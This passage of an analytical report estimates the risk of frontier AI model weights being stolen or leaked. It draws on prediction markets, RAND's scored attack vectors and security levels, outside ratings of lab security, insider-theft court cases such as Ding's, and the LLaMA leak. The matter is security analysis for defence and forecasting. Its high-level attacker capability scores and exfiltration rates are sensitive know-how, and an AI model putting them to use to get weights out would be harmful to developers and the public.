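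That result is weak evidence that the forecasters were right. Someone who had said 20% would also have expected a "no" four times out of five. Within a few months, the weights of Llama, another model that Meta had given only to approved researchers, appeared on the message board 4chan. The 1% forecast may have been reasonable for one model over eight months, but it would have been a poor guide to the risk of leaks from releasing models that way.

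The Llama leak prompted Manifold's *Will AlphaFold 3 weights be leaked by 2025-01-31?*, since Google DeepMind, like Meta, was approving applicants one by one. In January 2025 six traders put 11% on a leak, 6% on Google opening the weights to everyone first, and 83% on neither. The question defines a leak as the weights becoming public through any channel that Google or DeepMind hasn't officially approved, including a quiet release by employees. Proof requires two of the following: benchmark results that match DeepMind's, working protein predictions, analysis by established researchers, or confirmation from the company, for instance in a takedown notice. A Manifold question about Apple's on-device models only requires that the weights be available to download, so a security researcher demonstrating a leak doesn't count. Tests like these work well for public leaks but can't identify private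 thefts, which leave no public file to examine.

Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a third-party listing, includes two older Manifold questions about GPT-4. One was whether the model's weights had already leaked on the deep or dark web (9%, 35 traders), and the other was whether China had obtained them, with proof before 2025 (5%, 15 traders). Accrue marks both as resolved but doesn't list the outcomes, so the forecasts can't be scored. Even a "no" on the China question would mean only that no proof had appeared before 2025.

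### What a thin market's price is worth

A market price carries information because people who think it is wrong can profit by correcting it. This only works if there are enough traders and the potential profit is large enough to be worth their effort.

Small trades can move the price on the four-lab question. In May 2026, one trader lowered it from 43.3% to 39.6% by spending Ṁ78 on "no" shares. This fits a pricing rule in which traders buy from a shared pool and the number of yes shares in the pool times the number of no shares stays constant. Under that rule, moving the price from 41% to 18% would cost about Ṁ800. Manifold gives newcomers Ṁ1,000, so one person with a new account could more than halve the published probability, at least until somebody traded against them. The Russian question had seen only Ṁ107 of trading. Manifold markets often open at 50%, so its price may mostly reflect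 the starting value.

Real-money markets attract more attention than play-money ones. The Information reported that bets on the release of OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in one week. Prices on these markets can also reflect private knowledge. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that a handful of accounts on Polymarket, a real-money site, bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. Manifold uses play money, so an employee who knew of a weight theft would have far less reason to risk their job by betting there, and a steady price on Manifold is poor evidence that no theft has happened.

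Some of the traders are programs. The Ṁ78 trade was marked with a robot symbol, and in the comment beside it the program put the probability at 18%. Its reasons were that none of the four companies had disclosed a theft of weights, and that Anthropic had said nobody took any when outsiders gained access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Another robot comment, on a Ṁ62 purchase made when the price was around 54%, gave a probability of about 25%. Both estimates probably came from one program at different times, because the comment on the Ṁ78 trade gave the trader's total position as Ṁ140, the sum of the two purchases.

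The program makes a fairly good case against the market price. A 41% chance over the last seven months of 2026 corresponds to about 60% a year. According to the 25% comment, no major lab had suffered a documented weight theft in the market's two and a half years. The chance of no such theft in that time would be only about 10% at 60% a year, but about 43% at the rate implied by 18%. The risk may have risen recently, which would weaken this argument. Another of the program's reasons is worse. It relies on the AI 2027 security forecast, in which China steals weights in early 2027 and not in 2026, but Dean never attached a probability to that theft.

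Some AI forecasting programs deserve more weight than others. Lu (2025) tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. The best models appeared to beat the crowd but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters. A chart in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* seems to show AI approaching the Metaculus crowd by May 2026 but still far from the professionals. The chart covers only general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude, without added forecasting software. Metaculus found that adding such software improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model, so the best forecasting programs should do better than the chart suggests. Some programs may copy the market. In *The copier line*, an analysis of AI forecasts on market questions, one model's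 predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. The trader on the theft question disagreed with the price by more than 20 points, so it wasn't copying. But programs that read the same news articles are likely to make the same mistakes.

Distant deadlines make prices even less reliable, because a trader's money is tied up until the question resolves. Suppose a trader in December 2025 thought the Russian question had a 40% chance of resolving "yes" when the price was 50%. Buying "no" shares would give an expected gain of 20%, but over four years that is less than 5% a year. Even a trader who thought the chance was 10% would expect only about 16% a year. Traders can often do better on questions that resolve next week, so a wrong price can last for a long time.

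Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4 [metaculus]* gives two probabilities that can't both be right. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for more dangerous models. Five traders had left the chance of reaching it at 50% "before H1 2028" and 48% "before H2 2028", but the chance can't be lower for the later date. A trader could buy "no" on the earlier date and "yes" on the later one for a total of 98 and be certain of getting back at least 100. Nobody had done so, presumably because a 2% profit wasn't worth waiting years for.

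### From a question to the event one cares about

The yearly column in this table assumes a constant risk over the time left when each value was recorded.

| Question (shortened) | Value and date | Participants | Implied chance per year | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175-billion-weight model leaked or hacked (Metaculus) | 1%, 2022 | 57 | 1.5% | 1 January 2023, resolved no |
| Any frontier lab's weights stolen or leaked (Metaculus) | 57%, December 2024, possibly not the community forecast | 6 | 16% | End of 2029 |
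| The same question (Metaculus) | 68%, October 2025, with the same caution | 7 | 24% | End of 2029 |
| Training compute of exfiltrated models (Metaculus) | No forecasts | 0 | None | Various, to 2040 |
| Hugging Face incident confirmed to have taken OpenAI weights (Metaculus) | 7%, September 2026 | 14 | Does not apply | End of 2026 |
| One of four labs announces a theft by cyberattack (Manifold) | 41%, May 2026 | 36 | 60% | End of 2026 |
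| Theft publicly attributed to a Russian actor (Manifold) | 50%, December 2025 | 3 | 16% | End of 2029 |
| AlphaFold 3 leaked (Manifold) | 11%, January 2025 | 6 | About 75% or more | 31 January 2025 |

The yearly probabilities range from 1.5% to 75%, and their ranking makes little sense. The market on an announcement by one of four companies implies more than twice the yearly risk of the question covering any theft or leak at any frontier lab. Differences in wording can't explain this, because a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one over the same period.

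To judge whether one of these numbers bears on a particular event:

1. Write the event down before looking at any number, with all six of the details that an estimate has to specify.
2. Read the resolution criteria as well as the title, and look for incidents that would count for one and not the other. If every incident that satisfies the question would also be your event, the question's probability is a minimum for yours. If every version of your event would satisfy the question, it is a maximum. If there are exceptions in both directions, it is neither.
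3. Check when the value was recorded and convert it to an annual probability, unless the question is about something that has already happened. The 41% from May 2026 predates the Hugging Face incident and can't be carried forward to October.
4. Count the people and, on a market, the money. Treat a handful of forecasters as a small poll, and count several comments from one trader as one opinion. Be suspicious of a price that sits at 50%.
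5. Compare the number with those for broader events and later deadlines. If it is higher than either, at least one of the numbers is wrong.
6. Look up the site's track record. *Forecasting AI Futures Resource Hub* recommends checking a forecaster's calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, before relying on a prediction. A site's overall record probably owes more to its busy questions than to one with six participants.

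Suppose the event is that anyone copies a frontier developer's weights out of its systems between now and the end of 2029, whether or not the theft becomes public. The 7% on the Hugging Face incident doesn't apply, because those agents acted in July 2026, before this period. The Russian question counts earlier thefts that come to light before its deadline, so its 50% isn't a lower bound on this event's probability, and with three traders it would be weak evidence anyway. The question on any lab's weights is the closest match, though it includes accidental leaks and, in practice, leaves out thefts that stay secret. Its 57% to 68% comes from six or seven people and probably deserves less weight than the FAR.Labs poll of 27.

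## Inferring risk from security assessments

Besides using polls and markets, a forecaster can estimate the likelihood of theft by judging how well a company guards its weights, what each kind of attacker can do, and how often an attack would succeed. RAND's 2024 study is the usual starting point because it gives numerical estimates of what attackers can do.

### How RAND scored 38 ways in

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. The 14 company employees know the systems best, but they also have some reason to think well of them.

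The team listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine groups. It included a vector if it found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. The team then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each of the five attacker classes. Experts proposed scores, commented on the provisional results and debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND calls the scores a "center of mass" of opinion rather than averages.

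RAND also disregarded opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that criminals can't do something they have already done. The rule is sensible, but it probably raises scores, because past attacks can show that a method works but not that it doesn't.

### What a score means

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. Success here is a much narrower event than theft of the weights.

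Each score covers a single operation by the most capable kind of attacker in its class. The target is an average technology company with ordinary protections, roughly SL1, rather than a frontier developer. The operation counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker reach the weights, even if other attacks must follow. RAND's experts also had to account for whether the target has the weakness and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk of exploiting it.

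RAND's experts gave social engineering (tricking staff into giving access) a score of 5 for OC3, the class of criminal syndicates and insiders. This means they thought a leading criminal group had a better than 80% chance of making useful progress this way against an ordinary company. The score is not an estimate of the chance that such a group steals OpenAI's weights.

The table gives the highest score that any vector in each group received.

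| Group of vectors | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4 vectors) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Using stolen or guessed credentials (4) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Breaking the access control system itself (4) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Going around the main defences (3) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacks specific to AI (5) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks (3) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
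| Physical access (7) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Attacks through suppliers (3) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Recruiting, coercing or planting people (5) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Amateurs (OC1) score no higher than 3 on any of the 38 vectors. Lone professionals (OC2) reach 4 on two, social engineering and attacks on software the victim has not updated. OC3 attackers reach at least 4 on 13 vectors, ordinary state operations (OC4) on 18, and top-priority state operations (OC5) on 29.

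Scores rise most sharply for attacks that work through people. Bribery and extortion score 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3. Getting an agent hired scores 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so RAND's experts saw planting a spy as something states do. OC4 scores 5 on finding less well-guarded copies of sensitive data and on tampering with software or equipment the company buys. Even OC5 scores only 2 on planting weaknesses in security products and on military takeover.

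RAND's use of the word "feasible" can mislead. When the team decided which protections belong at which security level, it treated any score above 1 as feasible, so a "feasible" attack may have only a 20–40% chance of working. By that standard, nine vectors are out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states. (RAND's text says eight, but its table has nine.)

### Where the scores are weakest

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed much more about spying, physical break-ins and attacks through suppliers. They also disagreed more about states than about less capable attackers. The scores are therefore least dependable for the attackers that the FAR.Labs poll covered.

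RAND thought its scores might be too low. States may use methods unknown to the experts, and interviewees with national security experience said that most of the advanced state attacks they know about never become public. Cost estimates can also mislead, because a state that already owns a hacking tool pays little to use it again. RAND also assumed that the thief would be foreign, and a company whose own government wants its weights would be in a much worse position.

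The scores also reflect conditions in 2024, and RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very quickly, including social engineering and all five attacks specific to AI. Distillation, one of those five, scored 2 for OC3 and OC4 and 3 for OC5. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies now accuse six Chinese AI companies of using it on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. If the agencies are right, the 20–40% chance implied by a score of 2 looks too low for a well-funded company, at least if partial imitation counts as success. Distillation doesn't take the weights, so the accusation is weaker evidence about the other 37 vectors.

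Attackers also have better tools than in 2024. Meserole (2026) told a US congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents at every stage of hacking operations. Defenders have the same tools, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) describes a July 2025 meeting where some experts expected AI to help defenders fix software flaws faster than attackers could exploit them, but also to make it easier to deceive people. If they are right, RAND's scores for software flaws will become too high and its scores for social engineering too low.

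### What outsiders say about the developers

RAND did not publish a level for any company, so ratings of real developers come from people with partial knowledge. Jeffrey Ladish worked on Anthropic's security until 2022 and later led Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how people could misuse AI. He offered what he called an "informed guess" in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish 2024). Lisa Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants American developers to have the option of SL5 by about 2028. She gave an estimate in a May 2025 talk, *Security* (Thiergart 2025), and noted that no company states its level publicly.

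The Financial Times reported the newest rating in December 2026, citing security assessments and two people familiar with the matter, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately responded to its request for comment.

| Date | Source | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Ladish | Most labs between SL2 and SL3 |
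| April 2025 | Dean, using his own stricter definitions | OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2, Google perhaps at level 3 |
| May 2025 | Thiergart | Most finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, perhaps a few starting on SL4, some much lower |
| July 2025 | Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting | Many labs closer to universities or startups than to guardians of sensitive technology |
| December 2026 | Financial Times, via Daily Sabah | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 |

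The ratings agree well and barely rise over nearly three years. The companies could still have improved their security in that time, because RAND defines a level by the attackers it can stop. A company whose protections stay the same will fall to a lower level as attackers improve. Ladish recalled that Anthropic had two part-time security staff in 2022 and a few dozen people by early 2024.

The agreement may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because these people work in a small field and talk to one another. Ladish said that conversations with two of RAND's researchers had shaped his thinking. Five similar ratings may rest on two or three people's direct knowledge.

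Ladish took his rating to mean that most labs were fairly secure against opportunistic hackers, not fully secure against well-resourced criminals, not secure against moderately resourced state operations, and "definitely not" secure against a top state's priority operations. Thiergart thought that American developers were not on track even to have SL5 available. She expected it to require much simpler systems, possibly cut off from outside networks, and close cooperation between companies and government.

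Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, blamed the tools that AI companies share. In the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, he called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" even by the standards of other software. He said that outsiders rarely audit the built-in software of AI chips, and that the programs used in training depend on many others. Some come with a warning against using them where security matters. A company with excellent passwords and guards can still inherit these weaknesses, and because its competitors do too, a single flaw could expose several companies at once.

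### What the developers promise

Some developers state which attackers their security is supposed to stop. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it began applying a stricter security standard, ASL-3. The standard covered criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company.

Anthropic's 2025 standard excludes insiders whom RAND places in OC3, so a company that met but did not exceed it would fall slightly short of SL3. The Financial Times' sources put Anthropic at about that level in December 2026. The exclusion itself is also useful evidence, because a company has little reason to understate which attackers it can stop.

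Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's scale. It recommended roughly SL2 security for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These were targets for when a model reaches a given ability, so they do not describe the company's security at the time. OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed types of security controls without tying them to RAND's levels. Companies often revise these documents, sometimes making their promises weaker or vaguer, so an estimator should check the version in force when the model in question was trained.

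Meserole comes closest to speaking for the developers as a group, because he heads the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In his June 2026 testimony he argued that new AI abilities do not call for entirely new security practices, and that companies should build on established ones, such as several layers of defence, limits on access, constant monitoring and hired testers who try to break in. He gave no security level and did not say which attackers these measures would stop.

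His advice and Thiergart's warning can both be right. RAND's lower security levels consist mostly of established practices applied thoroughly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in their 2026 study of AI research secrets, thought that most frontier developers might already use the measures at the lowest levels but might need government help to reach levels 4 and 5. The dispute matters much more for the probability of theft by a state than by criminals.

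### Turning a level into a chance of success

RAND says SL3 "can likely thwart" OC3 operations but gives no percentage, so the claim might fit a defence that stops 60% of them or one that stops 95%. Dean's stricter definition requires a 95% chance of defeating one two-month attempt by the matching class of attacker.

A 5% chance of failure sounds reassuring until the attempts repeat. The arithmetic is the same as for yearly risks. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance q of success, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

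1 − (1 − q)^n

Six two-month attempts fit into a year. If q is 5%, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. Three years at that pace would mean 18 attempts and about a 60% chance of theft, even if the company met Dean's definition the whole time.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | One attempt | Three attempts | Six attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
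| 20% | 20% | 49% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

For a company at Dean's level 3, the top row applies to criminals and insiders. For states, level 3 implies only that the company falls short of level 4, so an OC4 attempt has a more than 5% chance of succeeding. RAND's scores suggest that the chance could be much higher, since OC4 attackers score 5 on nine vectors against an ordinary company. But an SL3 company has blocked or limited many of those vectors, and the scores don't measure how much this lowers the chance.

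Combining the scores doesn't give the probability of theft either. If a theft takes three steps and the attacker has a 70% chance at each, the chance of completing all three is 34%. If the attacker needs only one of three independent routes to work, at 70% each, the chance is 97%. Real operations combine required steps with alternative routes, and RAND did not estimate how they fit together. For an SL3 company facing a determined OC4 operation, estimates of 20% and 50% both seem defensible, and neither follows from the scores alone.

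The number of attempts is just as uncertain. RAND's OC4 operation has 100 people working for a year, so six such operations in one year would probably require several teams or several countries. The top cyber powers could run far more than six, but nobody outside those governments knows how many they aim at AI companies. Ladish thinks advanced states can break into almost any target but have to choose because of the expense. He expected leading AI companies to be high on their list.

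An estimate should therefore include the chance that anyone tries. If there is a 40% chance that a state mounts one serious operation against a company this year, and a 50% chance that the operation succeeds if it happens, the risk is 20%. The risk is also 20% if an attempt is certain but has only a 20% chance of success. The two cases would call for different decisions, since the company might gain more from deterrence in the first and from knowing that its defences already stop most attacks in the second.

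### When attempts are not independent

The 26% figure assumes that the failure of one attempt has no bearing on the next. In practice it usually does.

As with yearly risks, not knowing whether a company's security is good makes the formula's total too high. If there is a 95% chance that its defences would stop every attempt and a 5% chance that they would stop none, each attempt has a 5% chance of success. But the six attempts all succeed or all fail, so the yearly total is also 5%. A milder version of this is plausible, since a control that stopped one team will often stop another using similar methods.

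Dependence can also raise the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose six teams each have a 5% chance of success, and each tries a different door. If at most one door is unlocked, the chance that some team gets in is 30%, the maximum possible for six attempts at 5% each.

The chance of success can also rise from one attempt to the next. A failed attack may show the thief how the company's network is laid out or provide a stolen password that still works. Suppose the first attempt has a 5% chance and each failure adds two percentage points to the next, so that the sixth has 15%. The chance of a theft during the year is then 47%. But if the company notices the first attempt and repairs the weakness, later attempts are less likely to succeed. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how often companies notice attacks. Some participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting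 worried that companies often don't, citing long delays in detecting breaches, poor visibility into their own systems and reliance on outsiders to report intrusions.

### Whether the controls work

A rating may also be wrong about the defences. RAND calls judging which real systems meet its requirements "a challenging and even controversial task", and says that its lists of measures are not a complete standard. A company could adopt every measure on the SL3 list but configure one badly, or implement them all correctly and still face an attack that the list does not cover.

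People use the levels loosely. In her talk, for example, Thiergart estimated that most labs were about to finish SL2, but also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, which SL2 forbids. Either the labs with weights on laptops were among the weaker ones, or some labs were further from SL2 than she estimated.

A single security level for a whole company can also hide its weakest point. RAND considered five settings in which a developer must protect a model: training, research, the company's own use, the service it sells to the public, and copies that another organisation runs on its own machines. Security may be strict in the data centre that serves customers and much looser in a research group that needs to alter the model every day. A thief needs only one complete copy, so the relevant level is that of the least protected place that holds one.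 The public ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic do not specify which setting they describe.

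## Checking the estimates against insider cases

An employee with a valid login is already past many of the protections that security levels are based on. Prosecutors and employers have described in court what several such employees did at technology companies, including dates, quantities and methods that surveys can't provide. The best documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google.

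### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied material from internal files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him evade immediate detection. Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up began emailing him about a job as chief technology officer. By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded his own company in China, which proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips.

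Accounts of how much the former Google engineer took vary. The government counted 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* gives "more than two thousand pages", which probably covers only the documents containing trade secrets.

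The secrets concerned Google's own AI chips and the machines built around them, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. A competitor could use them to build a better data centre for training models. The charges did not cover model weights.

### How Google found out

Google logged file transfers and had a system for monitoring data that left its network, but it didn't notice Ding's uploads during the year he was making them. On 2 December 2023 he uploaded more files to a second personal account, this time from China, and Google noticed within six days. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. According to the Justice Department's dates, he downloaded the earlier files to his personal computer after signing that statement.

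Google learned around 29 December that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, nineteen months after the first and nearly eight months after the last. The evidence had been in Google's records, but nobody had looked for it until then. Investigators also found camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days in December when he was in China.

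### The verdict, and what remained of it

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts and kept the others (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison less a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The standard range was zero to six months, but the judge thought that did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing. In October the US State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former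 Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The acquittal on espionage depended largely on timing. Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023, and his company planned to sell to state bodies, but he had copied most of the files months earlier. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports Chhabria's view that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", and that no trial evidence indicated that his colleagues in China had government ties.

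An estimator who breaks down the probability of theft by type of actor should record Ding as a private thief who later looked for a state customer. A similar thief could supply stolen weights to a state that had never recruited him, and an estimate of insider risk that counts only spies would leave him out.

### What stood between Ding and the weights

Ding had permission to see confidential information about Google's data centres and, according to prosecutors, about the AI models that ran on them. He may not have had permission to copy the weights of Gemini, Google's main model. Prosecutors listed only general safeguards, such as badges, two-factor logins and transfer logs, so the case provides little evidence about how Google protects weights.

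Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents Ding took. Prosecutors answered that Google restricted the secrets in the charges to staff whose work required them. Either way, Ding's job allowed him to read the material, so he did not have to defeat an access control to get it.

Ding's method would not have worked for weights, because nobody can move a file that large through a note-taking application. Even at a generous 100 kilobytes a page, his 14,000 pages come to 1.4 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes. If a company also keeps weights off laptops, as RAND's SL2 requires, an employee in Ding's position would have to start the copy on a server and find another way to get the weights out.

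File size gives less protection against a patient insider who already has that server access. Over the 346 days of Ding's uploads, a thief could have moved all of Kimi K3 at about 4.5 gigabytes a day, roughly the data in an hour or two of high-definition video. That rate is about a thousand times Ding's average, so a monitoring system that missed his PDFs might have noticed it. But Google took more than a year and a half to find Ding's uploads, even though it needed only to search its own logs.

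### The claims against Xuechen Li

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. Nearly all the public information about his conduct comes from xAI. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025), the company alleged that Li had helped to train its chatbot Grok, and that he took its secrets in July after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling $7 million in xAI stock. xAI also claimed that Li admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports.

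In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that xAI's evidence justified a temporary restraining order against Li (*Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). The order barred him from discussing generative AI with anyone at OpenAI until xAI confirmed the deletion of its material. It does not establish that Li stole anything, because a judge can issue such an order on early evidence, before a full hearing. In June 2026 xAI's case against him was still open and he denied wrongdoing, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit*.

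xAI brought a separate suit against OpenAI over eight employees who had left for its rival at around the same time. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) names a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, who also allegedly took source code and other confidential material. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and dismissed an amended version on 15 June, ruling that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take its secrets, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports. She considered the questions that OpenAI had asked him a routine part of hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

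Those rulings concern OpenAI's conduct, so they neither clear Li and Fraiture nor confirm xAI's account of them. In an estimate, the Li case should count as perhaps half a case of document theft. Counting it as a full case because a judge issued an order would be a mistake, as would leaving it out because OpenAI won.

If xAI's account is right, Li probably had more direct access to the weights than Ding did. Engineers who train a model often have to load and save copies of it, so Li may have had permission to copy the weights, leaving monitoring as the barrier to stealing them. This is an inference from his job, since the allegations in these reports concern source code and other confidential material.

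### The cases side by side

An older Google case also involved a departing employee. Anthony Levandowski, who worked on the company's self-driving cars and later became an Uber executive, received an 18-month prison sentence after a plea agreement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, prosecutors told the court that he had downloaded thousands of files from an internal, password-protected server. Because he worked on a different kind of AI, his case is better evidence of how engineers behave than of how well chatbot weights are protected.

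| Person and employer | Legal position | Weights taken? | State involved? | Time unnoticed | Barrier to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Guilty of trade secret theft, appealing | Not among the charged secrets | Not proved | 19 months from the first upload | Possibly permissions; file size |
| Li, xAI | Allegations, denied | Not part of the reported claims | None alleged | Under two months, on xAI's account | Unclear; his job may have given access |
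| Fraiture, xAI | Allegations | Not part of the reported claims | None alleged | Unclear | Unclear |
| Levandowski, Google | Plea agreement, 18 months in prison | No, files on self-driving cars | None alleged | Unclear | Does not apply |

The Ding and Levandowski cases show that well-paid engineers at a leading company sometimes take valuable material they can access through their jobs. The xAI claims, if true, fit the same pattern. Ding began copying files as he started to look for work in China, and the other three took files, or allegedly did, around the time they changed employers. The risk may therefore depend more on how many people leave a company each year than on how many work there. If a research team has just lost a third of its members, that is a reason to raise the estimate for that year.

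Ding's case also shows that a company can take nineteen months to learn of a theft, though Li's suggests that it can take only weeks. Two cases are too few to estimate an average delay, and thefts that nobody notices never reach court.

None of these cases shows an insider getting weights out of a company. They also provide little evidence about spies, because the people in them copied files and then left for new jobs or ventures, which gave their employers a reason to investigate. Dean assumes that some share of staff are compromised, but spies of that kind, who stay in their jobs for years, would be much less likely to appear in a lawsuit.

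### Adjusting the insider part of an estimate

It helps to separate the chance that an employee takes something confidential from the chance that the something is weights. Let N be the number of staff with privileged access, r the chance that any one of them takes confidential material in a given year, and w the share of those takers who would choose the weights and get them out. If people act independently, the yearly chance that at least one insider takes the weights is

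1 − (1 − r × w)^N

If N is 1,000, the figure Dean assumed for his fictional company in 2024, and r is one in a thousand, there is a 63% chance each year that somebody takes something. The annual chance of losing the weights to an insider is then about 1% if w is 1%, 5% if w is 5%, and 18% if w is 20%.

The court cases provide evidence about r but almost none about w, and varying w moves the answer from 1% to 18% in this example. Estimating w requires finding out how many people can read the complete files, whether staff use the model through an interface that prevents copying, and whether anyone reviews large transfers. Estimates also shouldn't assume that the company would catch an insider within days, at least where that assumption relies on automatic logging.

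A rough calculation shows how little one case should change the total. Suppose an estimator thinks insider theft is equally likely to be common, with r at one in a thousand, or rare, with r at one in five thousand. With w at 5%, the average risk to the weights is 2.9% a year. Then the Ding case becomes public. The chance that at least one such case would surface over several years might be 95% if theft is common and, because there are many AI engineers, 60% even if it is rare. The case therefore raises the probability that theft is common from 50% to 61%, and the yearly risk to the weights from 2.9% to 3.4%.

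These inputs are invented, and anyone who had assumed that engineers never steal should change their estimate by much more. For most people who have thought about the subject, though, a change of half a percentage point is closer to right than a change of ten.

Readers may change their estimates more in response to the Ding case because its details are memorable. They can picture the colleague scanning Ding's badge and the one-way ticket to Beijing he booked after signing the statement, while the engineers who left Google without taking anything attract no attention. The case also looked different in January 2026, after the jury had convicted him of espionage for China. Anyone who raised their estimate of the risk from state-run insiders because of that verdict should have reversed most of that increase in August.

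The xAI suit is similarly poor evidence of how often departing engineers steal. Two of the eight employees it named allegedly took files, but xAI chose those eight because it suspected wrongdoing, and the accusation against the two remains unproven.

An estimator also should not treat the Ding case as evidence additional to the FAR.Labs polls. Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, eight months before the first poll, and the respondents, who were attending AI security workshops, had probably heard of the case. Their answers would already reflect whatever they thought it implied.

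## Checking the estimates against breaches and leaks

Trade secret lawsuits cover employees who take files to a new job. Weights can also get out through customers, contractors, outside hackers and, since 2026, AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. Five incidents between 2023 and 2026 give some evidence about these routes. Weights definitely got out in two of them, and both times the developer had already given the files to selected outsiders.

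### Copies in other people's hands

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta sent complete copies to those it approved. On 3 March somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta told The Verge that some people had tried to bypass its approval process, and that it would keep sharing its models with researchers. Nobody had to break into Meta's systems. The largest model was about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, a twelfth of the size of Kimi K3.

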